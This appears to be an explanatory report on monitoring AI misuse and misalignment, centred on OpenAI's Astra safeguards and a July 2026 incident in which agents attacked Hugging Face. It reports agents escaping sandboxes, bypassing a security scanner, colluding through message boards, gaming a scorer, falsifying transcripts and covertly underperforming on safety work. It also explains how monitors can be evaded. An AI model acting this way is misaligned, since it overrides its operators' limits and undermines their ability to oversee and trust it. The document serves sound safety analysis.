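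An API customer gets an error message instead, and nobody can resume the conversation. OpenAI tells the customer's developers not to retry the task automatically, to keep the records, and to show the case to whoever is responsible for the work. The protection an API customer gets depends on how its software connects to Astra:

| Connection | Monitor reviews the agent | Customer can receive alerts | OpenAI can stop the agent automatically |
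|---|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a preserved conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with separate requests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No | No |

In the second case, the requests carry no lasting label, so OpenAI can't join them into one trajectory. The monitor receives each piece of the task but has no conversation to stop. OpenAI excludes the Chat Completions API from this monitoring because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there, though its other safety checks still apply. At launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said the monitoring covered all of Astra's tool use outside the company. That seems to conflict with this exception if customers use tools through the API without reasoning. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the monitoring covered "most" internal and external settings, and all internal ones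 that involve tools.

These gaps affect the two kinds of adversary differently. A malicious customer can choose how to connect, but the misuse checks apply either way. A misaligned model usually can't choose, so whether the monitor can stop it depends on how the developer connected, which they may have decided for convenience.

Organisations can also opt in to automatic alerts, which go to a server they run. An API alert contains only a reference number, which the customer uses to look up the case. The lookup returns at most a category of concern, with no transcript. A record that OpenAI has paused a request means only that OpenAI registered the block, so the customer has to check whether the agent stopped. Personal ChatGPT accounts have no equivalent to these alerts.

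### When the reviewer is the culprit

One monitor checks users against OpenAI's policies, even if users disagree with them. The other checks the agent mainly against what the user wanted, so it makes sense to ask the user.

| | Misuse monitor | Misalignment monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | The user | The agent |
| Standard | OpenAI's policies | The user's instructions |
| Main evidence | Requests and answers | Reasoning, actions and instructions |
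| Timing | Can hold back an answer | Reviews work as it happens |
| Who settles a flag | OpenAI | The user or customer, where possible |
| Usual consequence | A blocked answer or lost access | A paused or ended conversation |

If the user is malicious and Astra is doing exactly what they asked, the misalignment monitor may not flag anything. If it does pause the task, the user can truthfully say they approve of Astra's actions and let it continue. The explanation that would help an honest user find a mistake may also show a malicious user what the monitor flagged.

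In this case, OpenAI's defence is the misuse monitor. Approving the agent's actions resolves only the concern about the agent and should not lift a block for misuse. If the task is a cyberattack, the misuse monitor can still stop the answer, and OpenAI can still restrict the account. This is a good reason to run both monitors on the same traffic, even though they share much of their machinery.

The protection is weaker for harm outside the topics that the misuse monitor covers. For example, an employee might tell an agent to collect colleagues' medical records from a shared drive. The cybersecurity classifier might ignore the request, because the employee already has access and doesn't need to hack anything. The misalignment monitor checks for transfers of sensitive data and might pause the task, but the employee would then be the one to review it. No one else would review it unless the employer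 has set up alerts, which give its security team a chance to notice.

OpenAI could reduce this problem by treating the user's decision as evidence too. A user who approves one paused task has probably just clarified an instruction, but if a user repeatedly approves transfers of other people's data, another person should review and resolve the flag. OpenAI would have to set the threshold for this review carefully, since an administrator whose job is to move personnel files would produce the same pattern.

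The opposite mistake, blaming a customer for an attack the model made on its own, is also possible. In a simulated test for the system card, UK AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. If this happened in a real customer's session, the misuse monitor might detect only the attack code, and someone would have to compare it with the instructions to find that the customer had never asked for it.

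### Half as many flags in 54,218 tasks

OpenAI also used its misalignment monitor before the release to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. For each one, it kept the conversation up to the last turn and had each model produce a new final turn. Another model simulated the software tools' responses and could run code in a rebuilt copy of the employee's workspace. The monitor then graded each final turn from 0 to 4.

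Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Severity 4 covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 4 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Severity 3 flags | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with severity 1 or 2 flags | 19.46% | 13.62% |
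| Tasks where the reasoning showed awareness of a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra received 53% fewer flags at severity 3. This reduction is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but with so few flags, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 69%. Astra did receive more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials.

The flagged cases look more like overeagerness than scheming. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took an access token from a running service and used it to read workplace messages on Slack without asking permission. In another, a rule allowed only reviewed code to go live, and Astra changed the deployment script to make an exception. OpenAI attributes most misalignment in coding to eagerness combined with a permissive reading of instructions, and Anthropic found the same with Claude Code.

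OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the chain of thought, so flags could fall without bad behaviour falling. If Astra behaved as badly as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe cases, these counts would mean it caught only about 42% of Astra's. That would be a very large drop in detection, but OpenAI did find Astra's reasoning less revealing, so some of the improvement could come from the monitor missing more cases.

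Evidence from outcomes suggests that much of it is real. OpenAI placed both models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and counted misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. GPT-5.6 Sol caused one 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. When the models also had instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%.

Astra may also have behaved well because it suspected a test. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed such suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags, though this doesn't rule out suspicion that a model didn't write down. To test how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI asked a model to pick the real trajectory from a pair containing one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from a perfect imitation,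 so the simulation was fairly convincing.

The test covered only the final turn of each task, so it would probably miss problems that build up over hours. The tasks also came from OpenAI's staff, and the company considers the results more useful for judging risk inside OpenAI than among its customers.

Even at the lower rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags at severity 3 and about 136,000 at severity 1 or 2. A company could send all the severity 3 flags to auditors, who would have to decide which were false, but it would have to handle nearly all the milder ones automatically or use them only as statistics.

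### Evidence that the suspect writes

OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's, and that Astra has more control over what it writes there. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI research suggesting that models become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was even harder to monitor this way in some tests.

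This matters much less for catching a malicious user. The user writes the request, and the answer has to contain something the user can act on, so a monitor can judge both even if Astra writes no reasoning. Astra's reasoning may add a useful clue, such as a remark that the request looks like an attack on a hospital. The user doesn't write the reasoning and usually can't edit it, so it is somewhat independent evidence. A user who has jailbroken the model may influence the reasoning, but the monitor can still judge the request and answer.

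If Astra itself is the suspect, honest reasoning would be excellent evidence, especially about its motives, which actions often leave unclear. An agent that does a poor job, for example, might be incompetent or holding back on purpose. But a scheming model that knows its reasoning may be read has a reason to leave out anything incriminating, so reasoning that looks harmless proves little. Astra's greater control over its reasoning is therefore worrying even if Astra isn't disposed to misuse it.

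Unlike auto mode's classifier, OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, which gives it more evidence against an overeager agent that openly explains its plan. Against a scheming agent, the monitor has to rely more on the actions. OpenAI thinks that highly destructive actions would usually be obvious, but that subtle misbehaviour is often hard to tell from an honest mistake.

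OpenAI regards the model's alignment as the main defence against misaligned behaviour and says there is "no substitute" for it. Monitoring is an added layer that catches some failures and shows the company what to fix in training. The company hopes that future models will never trigger the monitor. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring while a model is in training, when it is less sure of the model's aims, and more on alignment and other controls as the model gains wider access.

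This differs from AI control, which starts by assuming that alignment may have failed. It also makes the two layers less independent than they look. If Astra were scheming, the main defence would already have failed, and the monitor would be relying partly on text written by the scheming model. OpenAI has an easier job with misuse. For biological misuse, it trains Astra's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that an attack on one is less likely to work on the other.

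Critics doubt that the evidence of better alignment is strong enough to rely on this heavily. Transformer, a publication about AI, argued that OpenAI should not have launched a model whose good test results might partly reflect its awareness of tests. It quoted Greenblatt, who was not encouraged that specific bad behaviours had dropped from high rates to almost zero, because he thought OpenAI might be suppressing them individually without removing their cause. OpenAI's best answer is that it built several of the tests after Astra's training had ended, so it could not have trained Astra on them. Astra's results on those tests show some generalisation, but it may still have recognised them as tests.

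At the launch, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company would not scale further if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level. Transformer objected that nobody outside the company could tell what that level was. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes a later OpenAI report that Astra did worse work on some safety research and that the monitors mostly failed to flag it. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

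One remedy is to rely less on what the model writes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an internal misalignment monitor that starts with activation probes. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript before calling in a person. OpenAI already uses a similar design for misuse, where probes also feed a slower check. However, there are few real examples of scheming for the internal probes, as for other detectors.

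## Harm spread over many harmless-looking steps

Astra's misalignment monitor evaluates an agent's whole conversation instead of each action alone. OpenAI had learned the value of this earlier in 2026, when one of its models took steps that each looked acceptable but added up to things nobody would have approved. Malicious users can similarly divide a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. In both cases the monitor needs a record of earlier steps to evaluate them together, and it is often hard to tell which steps are related.

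### A model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from Paul Erdős. The model can work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a limited group of staff used it, the model often responded to a restriction by looking for a way around it, while earlier models stopped and returned to the user.

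In one evaluation, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. It was told to post the results only on Slack, but the benchmark's rules called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's rules. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, and then published its method. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in later records.

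In another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions and tried to get them, even though they were private. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it worked around the scanner. OpenAI's controls had mostly checked whether each action was allowed. The company concluded that it also had to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to remember them better. The new trajectory-level monitor checks everything the model has done so far for signs that it is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

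To test the monitor, OpenAI put the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It did not publish the counts. The test also used incidents that OpenAI already knew about when it built the safeguards, so the safeguards may do worse on new kinds of misbehaviour.

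At least one of the low-severity misses could have been worse. The model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another miss, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI restored limited access after the test and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

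This model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was working around the scanner. A monitor that read the whole trajectory therefore had very good evidence, which a scheming model would probably not provide.

### An espionage campaign in pieces

The group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 misused Claude in this way in its 2025 espionage campaign. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's software divided each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking credentials, and gave them to separate Claude agents without information about the wider operation. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences.

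Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack", but does not explain which system detected it or how much damage the group had done by then. During the ten-day investigation, its analysts used Claude extensively to analyze the data. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also started developing new ways to investigate large operations spread over many sessions.

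The plan was in a different place in each case. OpenAI's model carried out all the steps, so one log contained both the actions and the reasons for them. GTG-1002's software kept track of the attack and combined the results across sessions, so Anthropic had to reconstruct the plan from the pieces. Questioning the individual agents would not have helped much, because they did not have access to the plan.

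### Five scores that add up

The simplest way to judge steps together is to add up their scores. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a monitor sums the highest scores in a group of related requests and triggers a closer look when the sum passes a threshold. Suppose a monitor scores requests from 0 to 1. It flags any single request that scores at least 0.8 and any group whose five highest scores add up to at least 2.0.

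| Request | Score | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| List the computers on this network | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Find out what software they run | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Check which of these passwords still work | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| Copy the customer database | 0.50 | 1.85 |
| Sort the records by commercial value | 0.45 | 2.30 |

No request comes close to 0.8, but the total passes 2.0 at the fifth request. By then the database has been copied. A threshold of 1.8 would have let the monitor stop the copying, but it would also cause more false alarms.

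The monitor adds only the five highest scores because a long history would distort a total or an average of all the scores. An honest customer with 100 requests that each score 0.05 would have a total of 5.0, but only 0.25 under this rule. Averaging could hide the suspicious customer, whose average would fall to about 0.07 if they also sent 95 ordinary requests that scored 0.05 each.

A high total is still weak proof of an attack. Suppose an attacker is three times as likely as an honest customer to send each of the five requests, and that the requests are independent pieces of evidence. Together they multiply the odds of an attack by 3^5, or 243. If only one customer in 100,000 is an attacker, this customer still has only about a 0.24% chance of being one. An attacker would have to be ten times as likely to send each request for that chance to reach 50%.

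Real clues are not independent either. A security tester hired by the company might send all five requests in the same order, so the fifth adds little once the monitor has seen the other four. The total therefore justifies having someone read the requests together, but not banning the customer.

### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic had faced this problem by October 2024, when it released computer use, which lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a web page might come from someone testing the page or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. It is impossible to tell which from a single click, and a classifier that scores each interaction may give every click the same low score.

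*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes Anthropic's solution. A language model first summarises each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. This summary includes what the user seemed to want and any real-world effects. A second summary then describes the overall pattern, usually for one user, and cites the interactions that support its conclusions.

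Summarizing shortens the interactions enough to make the second step possible. Three hundred interactions of 100,000 tokens each total 30 million tokens, far more than a model could read at once, while their summaries, at 300 tokens each, total 90,000.

The second summary also includes a level of harm, which determines whether a person should review the case. The reviewer reads the summary first. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others, in case the cited ones are unrepresentative. Confirmed misuse can lead to a warning or a ban.

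Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. At 96% accuracy, about 12 of a user's 300 summaries would be too inaccurate to rely on. This hardly matters for a click farm, where hundreds of other summaries show the same pattern, but it matters more if one of the 12 covers the only dangerous thing the user did. That is a reason to also keep ordinary classifiers running, as Anthropic does.

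The summaries can also reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic told the model to report clearly harmful use even if its instructions did not mention it, and the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Apart from known red-teamers, the worst behaviour it had found was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces, so it has had little testing against serious attackers.

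A developer could summarise an agent's work in the same way, hour by hour and then day by day, but would have to choose the summariser more carefully. Anthropic used Claude to summarise what people did with Claude. That is reasonable when the people are under suspicion, but using a summariser from the agent's own model family is riskier when the suspect is the agent.

### Monitors that remember

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) later measured how much memory improves detection. They gave a monitor a separate memory for each user, which kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests from a history of 10 to 400. A language model read these requests together. Because the memory keeps the most suspicious requests instead of the most recent, an important early request does not drop out as the history grows.

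A large general model had an AUROC of 0.71 when judging single requests and 0.86 when judging users. A smaller specialised filter did better on single requests, at 0.76, but reached only 0.79 on users because it was worse at relating a user's requests to one another. False positives rose considerably when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's history.

That design works only if the company can trace all of a person's requests to one user. The 2026 monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues also compares requests from different accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request. The system then turns the request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and places it in a cluster of similar requests. Comparing a new request with a limited number of clusters is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. A language model reads the most suspicious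 requests in a cluster only if the latest request is suspicious enough by itself or enough combined evidence has built up.

They hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor with memory caught 81 to 87% of attacks while interrupting 2.4 to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% while interrupting a similar share. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor with memory caught 66% and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, with both interrupting about 1.5% of the harmless conversations.

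About 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay. Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions for two months. The monitor was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks, because people looking for jailbreaks tend to reuse variants of the same text across accounts.

But the false-positive rate is far too high for a large service. At 1.5%, the monitor would interrupt about 15,000 harmless conversations in every million. Anthropic's probe cascade refused only 0.05% of live queries, although it has an easier task. Instead of refusing anything automatically, a company could use the clusters to decide what its investigators should read, but 15,000 cases would still be too many for most teams.

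Other 2026 designs differ mainly in how they connect the pieces. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) trains a small model to recognise requests that serve the same purpose, even when their wording or field differs. The monitor retrieves the closest earlier requests and classifies the task they seem to form. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 24 real cyber campaigns and matched harmless sessions, and trains a detector on the network of links between a user's sessions. *TwinGate* (2026) is for traffic that a company can't trace to users. Most of these requests are harmless and many share a harmless purpose, so similarity alone can't justify blocking them.

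### Flagging at the right moment

A monitor that reads the whole history can also flag a conversation too soon. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) scored monitors on both whether and when they first flagged a conversation. A flag counted as well timed if it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that achieved the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a fraudulent email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would interrupt work that still looks normal, and one at message 71 would come too late.

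A monitor that was given only the agent's current message had an AUROC of 0.90 on harmful projects that a user had split into smaller requests. A monitor that was given the whole conversation had an AUROC of 0.96. With thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations, the second monitor flagged 96% of the harmful ones, but its first flag fell inside the window in at most 17% of them. Nearly all the badly timed flags were too early.

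Some of this is less serious than it sounds, because the monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent's harmful step. When Pramod and colleagues told it to rate the agent's actions instead of the purpose of the tasks, the share of well-timed flags rose to 43%, and the best monitor they tested reached 50%. An early flag on a real attack can still prevent harm, but an auditor who opens the case may find nothing wrong yet and dismiss it.

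Rating the agent's actions also let one monitor cover two threats, misuse and prompt injection. The monitor that rated the purpose of the tasks barely beat chance on the benchmark's prompt injections, in which the user is innocent. Rating the agent's actions instead raised its AUROC on these from 0.52 to 0.985, and lowered it by less than 0.01 on the divided projects. Pramod and colleagues point out that monitors in AI control already judge the agent's actions, because the agent is the only suspect. They argue that the same choice suits misuse, since a harmful plan needs the agent to act. However, they did not test agents with harmful aims of their own, and a single model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results.

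Pramod and colleagues' results for refusals show a limit to this shared approach. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, most of the monitors that rated actions still flagged 28 to 48% of the conversations. The researchers count these as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. That is clearly right if the agent is the suspect, but if the user is, a refused request is still evidence of what the person wanted, and a company might reasonably keep it in the record. A refused request should therefore raise the user's score but not the agent's.

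### Linking accounts and linking copies

The total in the worked example depends on the monitor linking the five requests. If each came from a different account, no account's total would exceed 0.60. Grouping requests by topic would link them again, but it might also combine ordinary requests from five unconnected system administrators and make them look like the work of one attacker.

Companies can reduce such mistakes by learning more about who their customers are, for example through the identity checks in Greenblatt's plan. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that without reliable links between accounts, a monitor with memory can't reliably stop such attacks while rarely blocking honest users. They also argue that stronger identification reduces access and privacy.

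Keeping a long record of a person's conversations reduces their privacy, because a year of questions may reveal an illness that one question about a medicine would not. Anthropic therefore applies the same access rules to its summaries as to the original conversations, and only its safeguards team uses the system. A separate Anthropic tool, Clio, looks for broad patterns across many users without examining each one as closely.

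For Astra, OpenAI improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations, and it lets its monitors read more context for users it considers high-risk. This spares most customers the closest monitoring. But OpenAI must first classify an account as high-risk, and a person who divides a project carefully may never send a request that triggers that classification. The wider context is probably more useful for following up a suspicion than for finding the first sign of misuse.

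The model may also detect the pattern itself. OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor when the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. This helps against a malicious user if enough of the project appears in one conversation, but it doesn't help if the model itself is pursuing the harmful result.

A developer can collect the record of its own agents much more easily, because it runs the computers and can log everything the agents do. OpenAI monitors all trajectories in full, including the chain of thought, for the internal development and use of Astra and similar models. Employees who use the agents still have some claim to privacy, but the company doesn't need to verify anyone's identity to find out which agent did what. It has less control over customers' agents.

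However, a complete log of each agent isn't enough when many copies work in parallel. If five copies each take one of the steps in the table, each log looks as harmless as the five separate accounts did. The developer can give every copy a label that records who started it, which task it serves and which agent launched it, then add up the scores for the whole task. It also has to connect copies that different employees started if those copies work on the same files or exchange messages. A monitor that reads one agent at a time could miss a joint effort by several agents, like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

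If the company catches one copy of a model stealing data, it has reason to suspect every copy, because they all had the same training, whereas catching one customer would reveal almost nothing about unrelated customers. It therefore makes sense to search for the same odd action across all copies, even in unrelated tasks. A single unexplained attempt to switch off a log might be a mistake, but forty similar attempts in forty unrelated tasks would suggest a fault in the model, even if the agents had not communicated with each other.

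## When misuse safeguards were absent: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers for cyber misuse during the test, and it later claimed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. This claim is the most direct evidence so far that defences against malicious users can also stop a model acting on its own.

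### What the agents were after

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a secret code from the program. Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt wrote the 2024 plan for catching misusers. They found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

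Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

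The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had got each code. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer, and only secondarily to find answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for answers, but agrees that worry about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the right code. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test checked only the code, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting it.

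Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the message board, and more than 90% of them joined in.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated because nobody had authorised it, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. The agents tried many times to deceive the automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The attack was therefore a clear case of misalignment but a weak example of scheming.

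### What OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its cyber classifiers because they would have blocked the skill that the test measures. It relied instead on a sandbox with no direct internet access, but the agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

The agents also lacked auto-review and the standing instructions in OpenAI's coding products that tell an agent to stay within bounds. Before the attack, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered most of its employees' use of coding agents and many of its largest training runs, but not these evaluations.

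The reason for removing the classifiers doesn't apply to the chain-of-thought monitors. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't make the agent worse at hacking, so OpenAI could have measured its hacking skill with the monitor running. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation.

### Hugging Face noticed first

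OpenAI's ordinary security monitoring picked up signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

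On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Within about a day, agents reached the internet again, and they soon set up a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

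Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, another security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and it found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among their files. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the keys and learned that it already had, which Willison (2026) picked out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. This exchange was how OpenAI discovered, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI stopped the tests and later paused some of its training.

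OpenAI's monitoring had raised two alerts before the attack. People investigated the cause both times but did not treat what they found as a reason to keep the tests stopped. Better safeguards that raised more alerts would have helped only if they had also blocked the agents automatically or if people had responded differently.

### "Would have prevented"

On 1 September, two days before it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that retrospective testing led it to believe its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented" the incident. It gave no data with this statement. Its technical report from the week before makes narrower claims about four safeguards:

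| Safeguard | Main purpose | What OpenAI reports from its tests | Figures published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Stop misuse | They would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe | None |
| Product instructions and software | Keep the agent within bounds | Attempts to break into off-limits systems can fall more than a hundredfold | Relative change only |
| Auto-review | Stop risky actions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested | None |
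| Chain-of-thought monitor | Detect misalignment | It would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach | Warning time only |

Of the four measures, only the classifiers are mainly a defence against misuse. The other three are meant to stop an agent from misbehaving, so even if all four together would have prevented the attack, misuse work would deserve only part of the credit. OpenAI also describes as preliminary the results for auto-review and for the instructions in its coding product.

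The hundredfold reduction is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. If half of all agents would otherwise have tried to break into off-limits systems, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 200. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. At that rate, about 100 of every 20,000 agents would still have tried, and the attack grew from the discoveries of far fewer agents than that.

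The claim about the chain-of-thought monitor concerns the version OpenAI was running in August, after the company had used lessons from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. The claim therefore doesn't show what the monitors of early July would have caught. These agents were also easy to catch this way, because they discussed the attack openly in their reasoning. The monitor would have alerted people, as the security tool did on 27 June.

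OpenAI was about to release a more capable model behind similar safeguards, so it had an interest in reassuring customers that the attack could not have come from its products. The claim may still be true, but outsiders can't check it because they don't know how many transcripts OpenAI tested, when the classifiers would first have interrupted the attack, or how often the same settings would have interrupted harmless work.

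The independent investigation did not fill this gap. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only a short period. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say it seems likely that the classifiers would have blocked many of the agents' actions. Their opinion carries some weight because they had about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models. But they did not test it, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes.

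Blocking many of the actions, or even most, might not have been enough. Suppose that the attack depended on one step, that 700 agents each tried it once, and that a classifier blocked 99% of attempts independently. The chance that at least one agent got through would be

1 − 0.99^700 ≈ 99.9%

That agent could then have posted its results for the others to use, as agents did throughout the attack. To keep the chance of any success below 1%, the classifier could have missed only about one attempt in 70,000. As in auto mode, so many attempts would have favoured the agents if each flag had blocked only one command, but OpenAI if the first few flags had shut down the whole run.

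### Why a misuse classifier can stop a model

An agent that breaks into a server for its own reasons has to write much the same attack as one helping a criminal do it. A cyber classifier scores that text, so it can block the attack without anyone finding out whether the user or the agent initiated it. No user asked for an attack on Hugging Face, so the classifier has to read the model's output as well as the user's request. OpenAI's production system checks both.

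The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' transcripts, but OpenAI's cyber classifiers initially interfered with this work. OpenAI had to give them access without the classifiers, and they describe this access as crucial to their work. The classifiers apparently responded to the subject, even though the investigators were trying to understand an attack, not carry one out.

OpenAI reports, as its main result, that the classifiers would have flagged the answers to ExploitGym, which are the attacks it had asked the agents to write. In production, the classifiers would therefore have prevented the attack on Hugging Face largely by interrupting the test, since they would probably have stopped many agents during the assigned work, before those agents had any reason to cheat.

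If an ordinary customer gave a public model a similar hacking task, the classifiers could stop it early, and the model would have less chance to move on to other targets. But the result doesn't show that the classifiers can tell an authorised attack from an unauthorised one. A company measuring a model's hacking skill needs to allow authorised attacks while blocking the rest, as does a security firm that uses a less restricted model to attack a client's systems with permission.

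In those cases, the company needs a monitor that compares the agent's actions with its instructions. ExploitGym's instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw in one program, which would have given such a monitor a clear standard. An agent searching for another company's passwords had plainly gone beyond that limit, even though hacking was its job. But the monitor would need a reliable record of the agent's actions, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

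### Harm that resembles no kind of misuse

A misuse classifier can help against a misaligned model only when the model does something that a malicious user might also want. The Hugging Face attack fits unusually well, since breaking into a company's servers is a common crime, but other parts of the incident don't. The first message board began in May when an agent posted a note asking whether anyone had a missing file. Agents could post such notes with the access OpenAI had given them, and a request for a file doesn't look like a cyberattack. A cyber classifier would have been unlikely to flag it, although a later board allowed hundreds of agents to combine their discoveries.

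The problem is worse when the harm is bad work. A scheming model helping its developer test a new safety method could choose a weak version of the experiment, leave out the comparison most likely to reveal a fault, and write up the result in a reasonable tone. The report would contain no attack code or dangerous chemistry, and an honest but careless researcher might have written the same report.

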